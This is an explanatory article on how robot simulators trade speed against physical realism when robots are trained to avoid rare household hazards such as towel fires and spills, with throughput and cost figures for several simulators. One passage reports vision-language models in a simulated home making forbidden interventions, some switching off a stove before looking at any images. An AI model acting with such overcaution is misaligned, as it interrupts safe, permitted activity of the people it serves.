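# Simulation speed versus physical fidelity in training robots to avoid rare hazards

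## What is traded when a robot simulator is made faster or more realistic

A robot simulator is a program that computes what would happen to a robot and its surroundings if the robot moved in a given way. Engineers use simulators to test control software before running it on a machine that could hurt someone. They also use them to train that software by reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm tries actions, receives a numerical reward for good results, and gradually adjusts the rule that picks the robot's next action, called the policy. A simulated robot can start a kitchen fire thousands of times without hurting anyone.

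More realistic physics takes more computing time per attempt, so a computer gets through fewer attempts in the same period. Tallavajhula, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *Task-Informed Fidelity Management for Speeding Up Robotics Simulation*, worked on a truck-unloading robot and called the trade-off between fidelity and speed inherent. A slow simulator yields too little training data, and a policy trained in a crude simulator performs worse. Sun, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *TongSIM*, described a similar split among existing simulators. Habitat is fast but simplifies contact between bodies, while Isaac Sim and OmniGibson have more realistic physics but need much more computation.

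A household robot clearing a table beside a hot stove can knock over a glass with its elbow, touch a hot pan, spill water on the floor, or put a towel on a burner that is still on. Cooking is the leading cause of fires in residential buildings in the United States, according to *HomeLoop* (ElMallah, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which presents a simulated home for testing robots. Household safety tests often use similar scenes. *MADRA* (2025) pairs an instruction to put a paper towel on the burner and turn the burner on with a harmless instruction to put the towel on the counter, and *HomeSafeBench* (2025) has curtains or stacks of paper beside a lit stove. The task list in *Safe Task Planning with Long-Term Graph Memory for Embodied Agents* (2026) includes cleaning a countertop with a water glass on it and cooking tofu with a blanket nearby. The robot usually clears the table without an accident,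 so a towel on a lit burner is a rare hazard, meaning a harmful event that ordinary training episodes seldom contain.

### One step of a simulator

At the start of each step of simulated time, the learning algorithm outputs an action, such as a target position for each joint of the arm. In the training framework for graphics processors that *Isaac Lab* (2025) describes, the program then processes the action, advances the physics through several short substeps, renders the camera images, restarts any episode that has ended, and assembles the next observation. The substeps have to be short because contact happens quickly, and with long ones the arm could move from the near side of the glass to halfway through it in a single substep. A simulator that tracks whether the pan is hot or the floor is wet has to update those facts too.

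*Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Ray, Achiam and Amodei, presents a set of environments called Safety Gym. Each step in these environments returns a new observation, a reward for progress on the task, a flag for the end of the episode, and extra information that includes the cost, a number that registers unsafe events and is kept separate from the reward.

Throughput is the amount of simulated experience produced per unit of real time, usually given in steps per second (SPS). Steps differ in length, so the same SPS can mean different amounts of simulated time. In the *Habitat 2.0* (2021) benchmark, one step consists of a rendering pass and four physics steps of 1/120 of a second, so it covers 1/30 of a second and 30 SPS is real time. *ManiSkill-HAB* (2024) runs its physics at 100 hertz and accepts a new action 20 times a second, so a step covers 1/20 of a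 second. At 1,000 SPS, *Habitat 2.0* therefore simulates about 33 seconds per real second and *ManiSkill-HAB* simulates 50. *ROS-X-Habitat* (2021) points out that simulation slower than real time loses much of its advantage over experimenting on the actual robot.

### Why learning needs so many steps

Common reinforcement learning algorithms learn little from each attempt. For the two simplest robots in Safety Gym, Ray and colleagues had the algorithm collect thirty episodes of 1,000 steps before each update of the policy, so ten million steps of training produced only about 330 updates. They trained the four-legged robot for 100 million steps. In *CRAX*, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) train for 500 million steps per run and normally repeat each run with ten random seeds, since results vary with the seed. If every step lasted 1/30 of a second, one such run would take more than six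 months in real time, and ten runs in sequence would take more than five years. According to *Habitat 2.0*, a hundredfold speed-up shortens a six-month experiment to under two days.

Hazards increase the amount of simulated experience that training needs. Ray and colleagues observe that algorithms that don't store old experience have to keep encountering unsafe events to learn about them. If the towel lands on the burner in one episode out of a thousand, a batch of thirty episodes will usually contain no burning towel, and the robot can't learn about that hazard from the update that follows.

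### Four kinds of fidelity

"Realistic" can mean at least four things in a simulator, and a program may do one of them well and another hardly at all.

Visual fidelity is how closely the rendered images resemble what a real camera would record. It matters when the policy takes images as input. For example, a robot can't learn to recognise a lit burner by its glow in a simulator that draws every burner as a grey disc. Habitat's early versions focused on visual fidelity, using scans of real buildings, because the task was to navigate through rooms.

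Simulators can also simplify motion and contact. Kinematic simulation moves the robot directly to its commanded position without computing forces, while dynamic simulation computes forces, joint torques and contacts at a high rate. In the physics-free mode of Habitat that *ROS-X-Habitat* describes, the robot is a cylinder 10 centimetres in radius and 1.5 metres tall, so the simulation cannot show an elbow knocking a glass. Another shortcut, called magical grasp, attaches an object to the gripper as soon as the gripper is near, so a wet glass cannot slip. *ManiSkill-HAB* turns magical grasp off for its speed comparison with Habitat. Contact can take much of the computing time. When Tallavajhula and colleagues profiled their simulated truck unloader, the parts that took the most computing time were the 45 flexible suction plungers on the arm, each with four links and four joints, and the hundreds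 of parcels that could touch the robot and one another.

Object state covers the tracked properties of an object beyond its position, such as whether a pan is hot, a glass full or a towel burning. Some of it is very cheap. In HomeLoop the temperature $T$ of a pan drifts toward an equilibrium value $T_{eq}$ with a time constant of 250 seconds,

$$\frac{dT}{dt} = \frac{T_{eq} - T}{250\ \text{s}},$$

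which is a line of arithmetic per step. Once the contents reach their ignition temperature the pan catches fire, and it goes on burning even if the robot then turns off the burner. Spilled water and draped cloth are harder, because the program must follow the changing shape of the material; OmniGibson simulates both. Slow hazards also use up steps. In HomeLoop's heating-pan task the fire starts 170 seconds after the smoke alarm, which would be 5,100 steps at Habitat's step length. An episode of 1,000 such steps would end after 33 seconds with the kitchen intact, and the robot would have learned that leaving the pan was fine.

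The last kind is the behaviour of other agents. Safety Gym has "gremlins", moving objects that the robot must not touch. HomeLoop's residents cook, sleep, watch television or collapse as the scenario file specifies. Sun and colleagues control their simulated people with a mixture of rules and language models. A resident who follows a script will not reach across the robot unless someone included that action in the script.

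The physical fidelity that trades against speed covers motion, contact, materials and object states, and a simulator can be realistic in some of these but not others. ElMallah and colleagues take heat, ignition and leak rates from published measurements but move all their robots kinematically, so their simulator can represent a towel catching fire but has no forces to topple a glass. In Safety Gym, the physics engine MuJoCo computes the robot's joints and collisions, so an arm could topple a glass, but nothing is ever hot. A "hazard" there is a circle on the ground with no physical existence, which the robot is penalized for entering.

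### What "caution" means to the algorithm

Researchers usually write the safety problem as a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), a decision problem in which the policy maximises reward while its expected total cost stays under a set limit. In the version that Ray and colleagues use,

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} r_t\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} c_t\right] \le d .$$

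Here $\pi$ is the policy, $r_t$ and $c_t$ are the reward and the cost at step $t$, $T$ is the length of the episode, $d$ is the cost limit, and $\mathbb{E}_{\pi}$ is the average over episodes under the policy. For the robot at the stove, $r_t$ might be a point for every dish that reaches the sink, and $c_t$ might be 1 on every step when the gripper touches a hot pan.

A designer could instead subtract a penalty from the reward, but Ray and colleagues argue that no one can tell in advance which penalty corresponds to a given standard of safety. If the penalty is small, the robot learns to touch the pan when that saves time. If it is severe, the robot may learn nothing, because staying away from the stove scores best. A constraint lets the designer state the standard directly, though it still reduces the reward the robot earns. Across the 18 constrained Safety Gym environments, adding a constraint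 to one standard algorithm reduced the amount by which it exceeded the cost limit to 2.6% of the unconstrained level, and its reward to 24%.

This formula requires little caution. In Safety Gym, $c_t$ is 1 on any step with an unsafe interaction, the limit is 25, and an episode has 1,000 steps, so a policy can do something unsafe on 2.5% of steps and still count as safe. It gains nothing by reducing its total cost from 24 to zero. The limit also applies to an average. If the towel fire happens in one episode out of a thousand and adds a cost of 1, it contributes only 0.001 to an expected cost that may be as high as 25, which is too little to make the constraint useful against it. The designer can give the fire an enormous cost or its own limit, or can change the constraint. Ray and colleagues mention capping the probability that total cost exceeds some level, or capping the average cost in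 the worst few per cent of episodes. Both give more weight to the worst outcomes, but both need enough bad episodes to estimate them.

A cost function also depends on the simulator, because it can only use what the simulator tracks. If the simulator doesn't model temperature, the designer cannot penalize the robot specifically for touching a hot pan and will probably penalize it for touching any pan, or for coming near the stove. The robot then learns to leave cold pans where they are. This is one cause of over-caution, in which a robot avoids harmless situations or fails its task because training made a hazard seem more likely than it is.

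Models can over-react even without simulator training. ElMallah and colleagues put six vision-language models, general models that take in images and text, in charge of the robot and smart devices in their simulated home. Among failed episodes, more than twice as many included a forbidden intervention as lacked a required one, and some models switched off the stove before looking at any images. The experiment tested the models without training them, so it does not establish how simulator training affects caution. But it does show that a test that counts only fires would give a high score to a robot that routinely interrupts safe cooking.

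### From gridworlds to simulated homes

Early environments for studying these problems were very small. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) used boards of at most ten by ten cells, four possible moves and episodes of up to 100 steps. In one environment, the agent can reach its goal faster by pushing a box where it can never push it back, and a score hidden from the agent deducts points for doing so. That score also rewards completing the task, so an agent that safely stands still can score lower than one that reaches the goal unsafely. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) moved to three-dimensional physics, with three robots that push objects, press buttons or travel to a goal among fragile "vases" and forbidden zones, in layouts that change every episode. Its successor, *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), added more robots, tasks for several agents, more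 realistic images for policies that learn from vision alone, and tasks for robotic hands that run in parallel on a graphics processor.

Simulated homes include the objects that make kitchens dangerous, but so far they have been used mostly to test robots. *IS-Bench* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents 161 household scenarios with 388 safety risks, built in OmniGibson. It checks safety conditions at the moment they matter, for example that no flammable material is near the burner before the robot lights it and that the stove is off after use. HomeLoop then added hazards that develop over time, whether or not the robot acts. In IS-Bench, a ready-made model chooses from 18 primitive skills, such as opening and placing, to form plans of 2 to 15 steps. Safety Gym and Safety-Gymnasium, by contrast, are designed to train policies over millions of steps. Environments fast enough for such long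 training have mostly contained coloured circles and posts instead of household objects.

### More experience, or truer experience

Researchers differ on whether slow simulation or poor realism is the more serious problem. Tomilin and colleagues call simulation throughput the main bottleneck when the simulation runs on an ordinary processor. Ray and colleagues expected in 2019 that simulators would fall short on the complexities of the real world, including human behaviour, and that training would therefore move to real robots.

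A little algebra shows why both can be right. Let $J_{\text{real}}$ be the expected cost of a policy on the real robot, $J_{\text{sim}}$ its expected cost in the simulator, and $\hat{J}$ the estimate that the algorithm forms from the episodes it has seen. Then

$$\hat{J} - J_{\text{real}} = \left(\hat{J} - J_{\text{sim}}\right) + \left(J_{\text{sim}} - J_{\text{real}}\right).$$

The first bracket is sampling error, which shrinks with more steps. The second is the cost side of the sim-to-real gap, the difference between a policy's performance in simulation and on a real robot, and more steps don't reduce it. If towels cannot burn in the simulator, a billion steps will give a very precise but wrong estimate that they are harmless. If they burn in perfect detail but the simulator is so slow that the robot meets only two fires in a month of training, the estimate will depend mostly on luck, and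 the fires will hardly have changed the policy. With a fixed amount of computing time, reducing one bracket generally means leaving the other larger. Which one to reduce depends on which is larger, and that may differ between the glass, the pan, the water and the towel.

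## How fast simulators produce so many steps

Fast simulators are fast partly because they compute less in each step and partly because they organise the computation better. To compute less, developers leave out some of the physics or render smaller images, which can remove a hazard from training. Better organisation mostly means running many copies of a scene at once on a graphics processor (GPU), which usually reduces realism less. Published speeds range from a few steps per second to more than 1.6 million, but they measure such different things that the ratio between them means little.

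### Computing less in each step

Much of Habitat 2.0's speed comes from not simulating liquids, cloth, rope, cutting or melting. *Habitat 2.0* states that its developers put speed ahead of breadth. In the simulator, a glass can fall off the counter, but it can't spill water, and a towel can't drape over a burner.

The simulator also skips the physics of objects far from the robot, because it assumes that only the robot and gravity can move things. Physics engines generally put an object to "sleep" when it comes to rest, which means they stop calculating its motion until something disturbs it. Habitat 2.0 also saves rendering time by reusing stored data for sleeping objects. These shortcuts matter little while the robot is alone in the house, but they would rule out a child pushing a glass off a counter in another room. A developer who added heat to the simulator would also have to keep updating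 the temperature of a pan on a lit burner while the pan was asleep.

The robot in these tests is a Fetch, a wheeled base with one arm. Motors with limited force drive the simulated arm, but the base moves kinematically over a map of the free floor, without contact between wheels and ground. *Habitat 2.0* cites earlier work in which policies trained this way transferred well to real robots. Such transfer is plausible for slow driving on a dry floor, but a simulated base without wheel contact cannot skid on spilled water or tip over when it brakes with the arm stretched out.

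Checking for collisions between detailed shapes is slow, so simulators use one shape to draw an object and a simpler one to detect collisions. Habitat 2.0 breaks each object into convex pieces, meaning pieces without hollows or dents, and lets users choose something cruder, such as a box around the whole object. With such a box, a glass behaves like a solid block. A box around a round pan has corners that stick out past the pan, and a robot that keeps bumping into them may learn to stay further from pans than it needs to. *Demonstrating GPU Parallelized Robot Simulation and Rendering for Generalizable Embodied AI* (Tao, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) presents ManiSkill3, a simulator that also simplifies robots' collision shapes. Its four-legged robots have collision shapes only on the feet, ankles and body, so the rest of the leg passes through objects.

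Small images save time in the same way. A 640×480 image has almost nineteen times as many pixels as the 128×128 images from Habitat 2.0's cameras. Those cameras have a 90-degree field of view, so at a distance of one metre each pixel covers about 1.6 centimetres. A stove knob four centimetres wide is then two or three pixels across, which is probably too few to show whether it is turned on. Tao and colleagues say that some manipulation tasks cannot be solved at low resolutions.

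### Magical grasp

Simulating fingers picking up a glass takes a lot of computation because the physics engine has to find contact forces that hold the glass without letting the fingers sink into it. It finds these forces by repeated correction, and fewer rounds of correction make the simulation faster but less exact. ManiSkill3 reduces the number of rounds in its drawing and cleaning tasks, where the grip on the tool doesn't matter much.

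Magical grasp avoids the problem. In Habitat 2.0, the policy outputs one number for the gripper. If the number is positive, the nearest object within 15 centimetres snaps into an empty gripper and cannot slip. If it is negative, the gripper releases the object, which falls. *Habitat 3.0* (Puig, Undersander and colleagues, 2023) uses a similar shortcut for putting things down. Once the gripper is within 15 centimetres of the target, the simulator teleports the object there.

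Leaving out the details of how a robot grasps and places objects reduces the computation per step. It also makes learning easier, since the robot doesn't have to discover how to close its fingers around a handle. But it removes most of the ways to break a glass. The fingers can't knock the glass over as they close, and the robot can't set it down half off the edge of the counter. A policy trained this way never encounters those accidents, however many steps it trains for.

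Tao and colleagues write that Habitat supports only magical grasp and has no contact-rich physics for manipulation. *Habitat 2.0* claims that the simulator fully supports the mechanics of grasping, and that magical grasp is a simplification of the task that users can easily undo. The disagreement may stem from the furniture models, which can prevent a grasp even if the engine is able to simulate it. When Tao and colleagues moved Habitat's apartment into ManiSkill3, they had to repair some of the collision shapes for doors and drawers, which were wrong and did not allow physical grasping.

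### How much time the shortcuts save

In its introduction, *Habitat 2.0* reports 1,200 steps per second (SPS) for a Fetch robot "interacting" in a furnished apartment. In the benchmark, the simulator reaches that speed when the robot is idle, which means it makes random movements in the middle of the living room, away from the furniture. In a second test, where the robot follows a recorded sequence of movements beside the fridge, the speed drops to 510 SPS. When sixteen copies of the simulation share one GPU, the gap widens, with 8,186 SPS in the idle test and 1,660 in the fridge test. On eight GPUs, the speeds are 25,734 and 7,699 SPS.

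The developers also switched off groups of shortcuts to measure how much speed each added. Without the physics shortcuts, the simulation of a single idle robot slowed from 1,191 SPS to 271, while the simulation of the robot at the fridge slowed only from 510 to 358. With sixteen copies on one GPU, the fridge simulation ran at 1,660 SPS with the physics shortcuts and 1,606 without them. These shortcuts therefore save the most time when the robot is idle. Most kitchen accidents happen when the robot is touching or nearly touching something, so a designer who wanted fuller physics around the stove might lose less speed than the headline figure suggests. The simulator doesn't model heat or liquids, with or without the shortcuts, so the test doesn't measure how much adding them would slow it.

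Some of Habitat's speed involves no loss of realism. With every listed optimisation off, the idle robot still ran at 242 SPS, against 100 reported for iGibson, an older home simulator built on the same physics engine. *Habitat 2.0* attributes the difference to connecting the physics and rendering code at a lower level. The developers also gained speed by overlapping physics, which ran on the ordinary processor (CPU), with rendering, which ran on the GPU. The two took about equally long, and each had sat idle while the other ran. To run them at the same time, the developers let the policy choose its action from the previous step's image, which was 1/30 of a second old. Real cameras have delays too, and *Habitat 2.0* cites studies in which adding such a delay improved transfer to real robots.

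Habitat 3.0 added simulated people and limited the computation they need by preparing most of the work in advance. It stores twelve body shapes and a single walking cycle taken from recorded human motion. To walk somewhere, a simulated person turns rigidly on the spot, then replays the cycle until it reaches the next waypoint. To pick something up, it blends stored reaching poses, and the object attaches to the hand without any simulated forces. On one GPU, sixteen environments with a robot and a person in each produced a total of 1,191 frames per second, compared with 1,345 with two robots in each. The simulated people don't stumble or pull a hand back from a hot pan, so a robot can't learn from them to allow for these reactions.

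### Thousands of copies on one GPU

A CPU can run relatively few copies of an environment at once. In *Isaac Gym*, Makoviychuk, Wawrzyniak and colleagues (2021) calculate that a 64-core processor with one environment per thread could run up to 128. A GPU suits the job better because it does thousands of small calculations simultaneously, and the physics engine can divide its work by individual shape, body or joint. Isaac Gym, a simulator from the chip maker NVIDIA, therefore puts all the copies into one physics scene, where they can't touch one another.

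Earlier simulators ran physics on the GPU but lost time copying data. After each step, they sent the positions of all the bodies to the CPU, which computed observations and rewards and sent them back to the GPU. The neural network there chose actions, which passed through the CPU again before the next physics step. Isaac Gym avoids these transfers by keeping physics, observations, rewards and learning in GPU memory, which saves time without removing any of the physics.

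Makoviychuk and colleagues repeated an OpenAI experiment in which a robotic hand learns to turn a cube to a target orientation. OpenAI had used 6,144 CPU cores and eight GPUs for 30 hours. Isaac Gym reached a similar standard, twenty successful turns in a row, in about an hour on one GPU. With a policy network that has memory, OpenAI took 17 hours and Isaac Gym took 6. The two teams used different physics engines and GPU generations, so keeping data in GPU memory explains only part of the speedup, but Isaac Gym still used far less hardware.

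Batching has its own limits. NVIDIA's *Isaac Lab*, which describes the successor to Isaac Gym, notes that changes to quantities such as friction and mass still have to go through the CPU. Simulating a water spill that makes the floor slippery in some copies but not others would require such a change. Making the copies differ is also harder than repeating one scene. In ManiSkill3, each copy can hold different objects or even a different room, which Tao and colleagues present as a distinguishing feature.

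The number of copies also affects how much of each episode goes into one update. Makoviychuk and colleagues kept the amount of data per update roughly constant, so when they doubled the copies, they halved the steps taken from each. With 16,384 robotic hands, each update used eight steps per hand, or about 0.13 seconds of simulated time. The episode continues across updates, but the algorithm has to estimate what would have followed each fragment. When the team trained a simulated humanoid to walk, using more than 4,096 copies lengthened training and produced worse gaits until they doubled the length of the fragments. In HomeLoop, the pan fire starts 170 seconds after the smoke alarm, a span of more than 1,200 eight-step fragments. Thousands of copies therefore help most with accidents that happen quickly, such as a knocked glass.

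### Adding cameras

The highest speeds come from policies that receive joint angles and object positions directly from the simulator instead of using cameras. *Isaac Lab* reports speeds for two such tasks on eight GPUs, with learning time included. Training an arm and hand to lift an object ran at over 900,000 frames per second, and training an arm to open a cabinet drawer ran at over 1.6 million. Isaac Lab can simulate cloth and liquids, but neither task includes them.

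Adding cameras slows the whole system down, because rendering usually takes more time than physics. The ordinary method renders each camera separately, and in NVIDIA's test on a GPU with 96 gigabytes of memory, it ran out of memory beyond 48 cameras. Tiled rendering draws the views of all the cameras in a single pass as tiles in one large picture, then cuts the picture up, so one GPU can serve several thousand environments. This reduces image quality a little, because the steps that remove noise and smooth edges work best on single images.

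Tracing rays from the camera and recording only how far each travels takes even less computation. In late 2025, Isaac Lab's version returned distances without colour, and on a single GPU it was faster than tiled rendering in NVIDIA's test of a hand that learns from images. A distance image shows the robot where the pan is, but it omits the glow of the burner underneath, which the robot would need to recognise this hazard.

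ManiSkill3 gives a rough idea of how much images slow training. A simulated arm learned to pick up a cube in about one minute when it received the cube's position, and in about ten minutes when it had to find the cube in 128×128 images. The extra time goes partly to rendering and partly to learning to interpret the images, but the experiment doesn't separate the two.

### A furnished apartment at 2,000 frames per second

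Clearing a kitchen is much more complex than lifting a cube from a bare table. Tao and colleagues report simulating a whole furnished apartment at over 2,000 frames per second with rendering. They compare this with about 25 frames per second for RoboCasa, a simulator of realistic kitchens in which robots also grasp objects physically, and attribute the difference to RoboCasa's lack of GPU batching.

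The eightyfold ratio reflects the total experience from all the batched copies, so it doesn't mean that each apartment runs eighty times faster. In Habitat 3.0, one environment with a robot and a person ran at 136 frames per second by itself. Sixteen running together reached a total of 1,191, or about 74 each.

ManiSkill3 borrowed its apartment from Habitat 2.0, where the robot at the fridge ran at 1,660 SPS on one 2018-generation GPU, not far below ManiSkill3's figure. ManiSkill3's advantage in this apartment is that it can reach such speeds with physical grasping.

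ManiSkill3 still simplifies the physics. Its Fetch robot moves using one joint that slides the base and another that rotates it, instead of turning wheels. In rooms imported from another simulator, tables and televisions are immovable, so the robot can't pull a television down on someone. Dirt on a table is a set of small thin cylinders, prepared in advance, that vanish when the cleaning tool passes over them. This represents a stain with little computation, but a puddle made of such cylinders wouldn't spread. The simulator also includes sand and water that flow, but those environments don't run in batches because a single one already occupies much of a GPU.

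### How to read a throughput figure

| Measurement | Scene | Cameras | Learning time counted | Steps or frames per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puig and colleagues, one GPU | Robot and person in a home | Yes | No | 1,191 |
| *Habitat 2.0*, one GPU | Robot at a fridge in an apartment | Yes | No | 1,660 |
| Tao and colleagues | Furnished apartment | Yes | No | over 2,000 |
| Makoviychuk and colleagues, one GPU | Four-legged robots on flat ground | No | Average during training | 540,000 |
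| *Isaac Lab*, eight GPUs | Arm opening a drawer | No | Yes | over 1.6 million |

To compare two of these rates, a reader first has to convert steps into time. If each step covers $\Delta t$ seconds of simulated time, then

$$\text{simulated seconds per real second} = \text{SPS} \times \Delta t .$$

The four-legged robots in Isaac Gym take a new action every 1/60 of a second, so 540,000 SPS gives $540{,}000 \times 1/60 = 9{,}000$ simulated seconds per real second, and an hour of training covers a little more than a year. Each step for the robot at Habitat 2.0's fridge lasts 1/30 of a second, so 1,660 SPS gives about 55 simulated seconds per real second. Isaac Gym is therefore 325 times faster in steps but only 163 times faster in simulated time. Developers can also change the number of steps without changing the physics. Isaac Gym has two versions of its robotic hand, both with physics steps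 of 1/120 of a second, but one takes a new action every 1/60 of a second and the other every 1/20. The second version has a third as many steps for the same amount of simulated time.

Most of the remaining factor of 163 comes from what is in the scene. The robots on flat ground have no cameras, furniture or loose objects, while the robot at the fridge has two cameras and an apartment around it. Even within Isaac Gym, on the same GPU, the peak rate fell from 700,000 SPS for the four-legged robot to 200,000 for the humanoid and 150,000 for the hand with its cube. For someone planning to train a robot beside a stove, the rate for the hand, whose fingers keep making and breaking contact with the cube, is a better guide than the rate for robots running on flat ground.

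Speed also depends on hardware. Isaac Lab's 1.6 million frames per second come from eight GPUs, or about 200,000 each. The CPU matters even when the physics runs on the GPU. In the drawer task, a workstation with one GPU and a very fast CPU ran nearly as fast as a server with two GPUs.

Learning time can take up most of a training run, and many benchmarks leave it out. Isaac Lab's training benchmarks divide the number of steps by simulation time plus learning time, but its camera benchmarks divide the number of rendered frames by simulation time alone, and both results are labelled "FPS". Using Habitat 3.0, Puig and colleagues trained a robot for about 100 million steps to pick up objects, which took roughly a day on eight GPUs. Together, the eight GPUs ran about 1,160 steps per second, slightly fewer than the same simulator ran on a single GPU in the speed test. The tasks weren't identical,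 but anyone who planned a project around the benchmark figure would have greatly underestimated the training time.

Which simulator is faster can depend on the settings, even in a careful comparison. Tao and colleagues matched ManiSkill3 and an early version of Isaac Lab as closely as they could, using the same physics engine, step lengths and accuracy settings on the simple task of balancing a pole on a cart. ManiSkill3 was up to twice as fast with large images. Isaac Lab was up to 1.25 times as fast with small images and many copies of the task. The two simulators also draw images differently, and Tao and colleagues warn that the result may not hold for other scenes.

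The Habitat 2.0 and Isaac Gym measurements date from 2021, Habitat 3.0's from 2023 and ManiSkill3's from 2024, and newer GPUs would raise all of them. The Isaac Lab figures are from November 2025, when NVIDIA was preparing to add a new physics engine, Newton, partly to remove the remaining CPU bottlenecks.

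## What fluids, cloth and object states cost

The fast simulators described so far mostly leave out water, cloth and heat. OmniGibson includes all three. In its developers' measurements, fluids and cloth together took more than half the time of every step, while updating temperatures, wetness and similar states took between about 10% and 22%. A simulated hot pan can therefore take much less computing time than a simulated spill. Newer physics engines simulate cloth faster, but running many copies of a simulation on a GPU helps much less with cloth than with rigid objects.

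### One step of OmniGibson

*BEHAVIOR-1K* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) presents OmniGibson, a simulator for 1,000 everyday activities, most of them chosen by asking 1,461 people what they wanted robots to do for them. Many involve cleaning or cooking, and more than half could not be simulated without fluids, cloth or other soft materials.

At each step, NVIDIA's physics engine PhysX 5 moves the robot, the rigid objects, and any fluid and cloth. OmniGibson then updates object states such as temperature. Next, a component called the Transition Machine checks whether any group of objects meets the conditions for turning into something else. For example, dough that reaches a set temperature inside an oven becomes a pie, so the simulator doesn't have to model the physics of baking. Finally, the renderer draws the robot's camera image by ray tracing, which follows the paths of light through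 the scene. Ray tracing produces realistic shadows and reflections but takes longer than simpler rendering.

### Water and towels as particles

A simulator can track a rigid glass with only one position and one orientation, however large the glass is. Water and cloth change shape, so OmniGibson represents them as many small particles that move separately.

PhysX moves these particles by a method called position-based dynamics. Traditional particle solvers work out velocities first. Position-based dynamics first finds positions that satisfy a set of constraints: for instance, particles can't pass through the counter, water must keep its volume, and neighbouring points on a towel must stay about the same distance apart. The solver then calculates each particle's velocity from the distance it moved during the step,

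$$v = \frac{x_{\text{new}} - x_{\text{old}}}{\Delta t}.$$

According to NVIDIA's *GPU Simulation*, this order makes the simulation more stable and allows longer time steps. The solver still has to go over the particles several times, because moving one to satisfy a constraint can break the constraints on its neighbours. More particles mean more constraints to correct, so simulating a spill in fine detail takes more computation than simulating it coarsely.

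### How heat and wetness pass between objects

At every step, OmniGibson checks whether a pan is near or inside a heat source that is switched on, and if so raises the pan's temperature. It doesn't calculate how heat flows through the pan. By default, a flammable object catches fire at 300 °C and a liquid boils at 100 °C. The program also stores the highest temperature that food has reached, so burnt food stays burnt after it cools. To save time, it tracks temperature only for the kinds of object that need it, such as apples but probably not tables.

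A towel absorbs the water particles it touches and, by default, counts as soaked at 50 particles. A glass counts as filled when the liquid particles inside it take up at least half its volume. It breaks when another object presses or strikes it with more than a set force. The breaking rule adds little computation because it uses contact forces that the physics engine has already computed.

Simple rules like these leave out some interactions between states. OmniGibson's rule for fire depends only on temperature, so a soaked towel ignites at the same temperature as a dry one. A robot trained with this rule could not learn that a wet towel is safer beside a burner unless a developer made wetness affect heating.

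### The price of each feature

Li and colleagues measured OmniGibson's speed in two homes, one with 81 objects and one with 621. They ran a single copy of the simulator on one GPU, with a stationary robot and 128×128 camera images. Each step covered 1/60 of a second, so 60 steps per second (SPS) is real time. The times in brackets are converted from the measured speeds.

| Features in use | 81 objects | 621 objects |
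|---|---|---|
| Everything | 24 SPS (41.7 ms per step) | 11 SPS (90.9 ms) |
| No fluid or cloth | 58 SPS (17.2 ms) | 26 SPS (38.5 ms) |
| No object-state updates either | 77 SPS (13.0 ms) | 55 SPS (18.2 ms) |
| No robot either | 90 SPS (11.1 ms) | 60 SPS (16.7 ms) |

The removals have to be cumulative for these numbers to add up. If each row had removed just one feature from the full simulator, the three savings in the small home would total 84 milliseconds, twice the length of the whole step. The cost $c$ of a feature in milliseconds is therefore the difference between one row and the next,

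$$c = \frac{1000}{s_{\text{with}}} - \frac{1000}{s_{\text{without}}},$$

where $s_{\text{with}}$ and $s_{\text{without}}$ are the speeds in SPS before and after the removal.

In the small home, fluids and cloth take about 24 milliseconds per step, object states about 4 and the robot about 2. The remaining 11 cover the rigid objects, the camera image and general overhead. In the large home, fluids and cloth take about 52 milliseconds, object states about 20, the robot between 1 and 2, and everything else about 17. These figures are approximate because the published speeds are rounded to whole numbers, so 11 SPS could mean anything from 87 to 95 milliseconds per step.

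Speed gains are a misleading measure of how much time each feature takes. In the large home, removing fluids and cloth adds 15 SPS and then removing object states adds 29, even though object states take less time. The second gain is larger because the step is already much shorter by then, and saving the same number of milliseconds from a shorter step adds more SPS. If a developer removed object states but kept fluids and cloth, the speed would probably rise only from 11 to about 14 SPS.

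"Rich physics" is therefore a group of features that slow a simulation by very different amounts. To simulate a pan that overheats, a developer needs object states but may not need particles. In the small home, leaving out fluids and cloth would make the simulation more than twice as fast, and it would still model heat. A developer who wants the robot to deal with a wet floor has to accept the slower fluid simulation or find a simpler way to represent the water.

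The difference also matters for hazards that develop slowly. In HomeLoop, 170 seconds pass between the smoke alarm and the pan fire, which would be 10,200 steps at OmniGibson's step length. With everything on, simulating that wait would take about seven minutes in the small home and more than fifteen in the large one. Without fluids and cloth, it would take about three minutes in the small home and about six and a half in the large one.

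With all its features on, OmniGibson ran at 0.4 times real time in the small home and about 0.2 times in the large one. The older iGibson, which had only rigid objects, ran at 100 SPS. *iGibson 1.0* (Shen, Xia and colleagues, 2020) reported steps of 1/30 of a second, so that speed was 3.3 times real time. The hardware differed, but the gap is large enough to change what kind of training is practical. At 24 SPS, a single copy of OmniGibson would take 48 days to simulate 100 million steps, the length of a run used to train a robot to pick up objects in Habitat 3.0, not counting learning time.

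Li and colleagues trained their own policies for only 30,000 steps, and even in a simulator built for realism, they had to give up some realism to train at all. In the runs that succeeded, each action was a whole movement, such as picking up an object or driving to a table, and the simulator saved time by placing the robot directly at the end. They also used a stricter form of magical grasp, which worked only once all the fingers touched the object.

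### Why these prices may not hold elsewhere

Fluids and cloth may slow OmniGibson down partly because of the way it runs them. According to Stanford's *Speed Optimization*, a page of the simulator's documentation, developers must turn on GPU physics to use particles and fluids, and doing so lowers performance. GPUs make other simulators fast, but one copy of a home may not give a GPU enough calculations to do at once. NVIDIA's *Isaac Sim Performance Optimization Handbook* says only that GPU physics can "potentially" speed up a simulation, and adds that the GPU must be powerful and not already busy with other work. OmniGibson's ray tracing uses the same GPU. Part of the 24 milliseconds could therefore come from switching to GPU physics, and that part would be the same for one glass of water or ten.

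The robot in the speed test also stood still. Li and colleagues don't give the number of particles in either home, and a robot that knocked over a full jug could make the fluid slow the simulation more than the test suggests. The test may also understate the slowdown from object states, because Li and colleagues measured it after removing fluids and cloth. Checking whether a towel is soaked takes more computation when there is water for it to touch.

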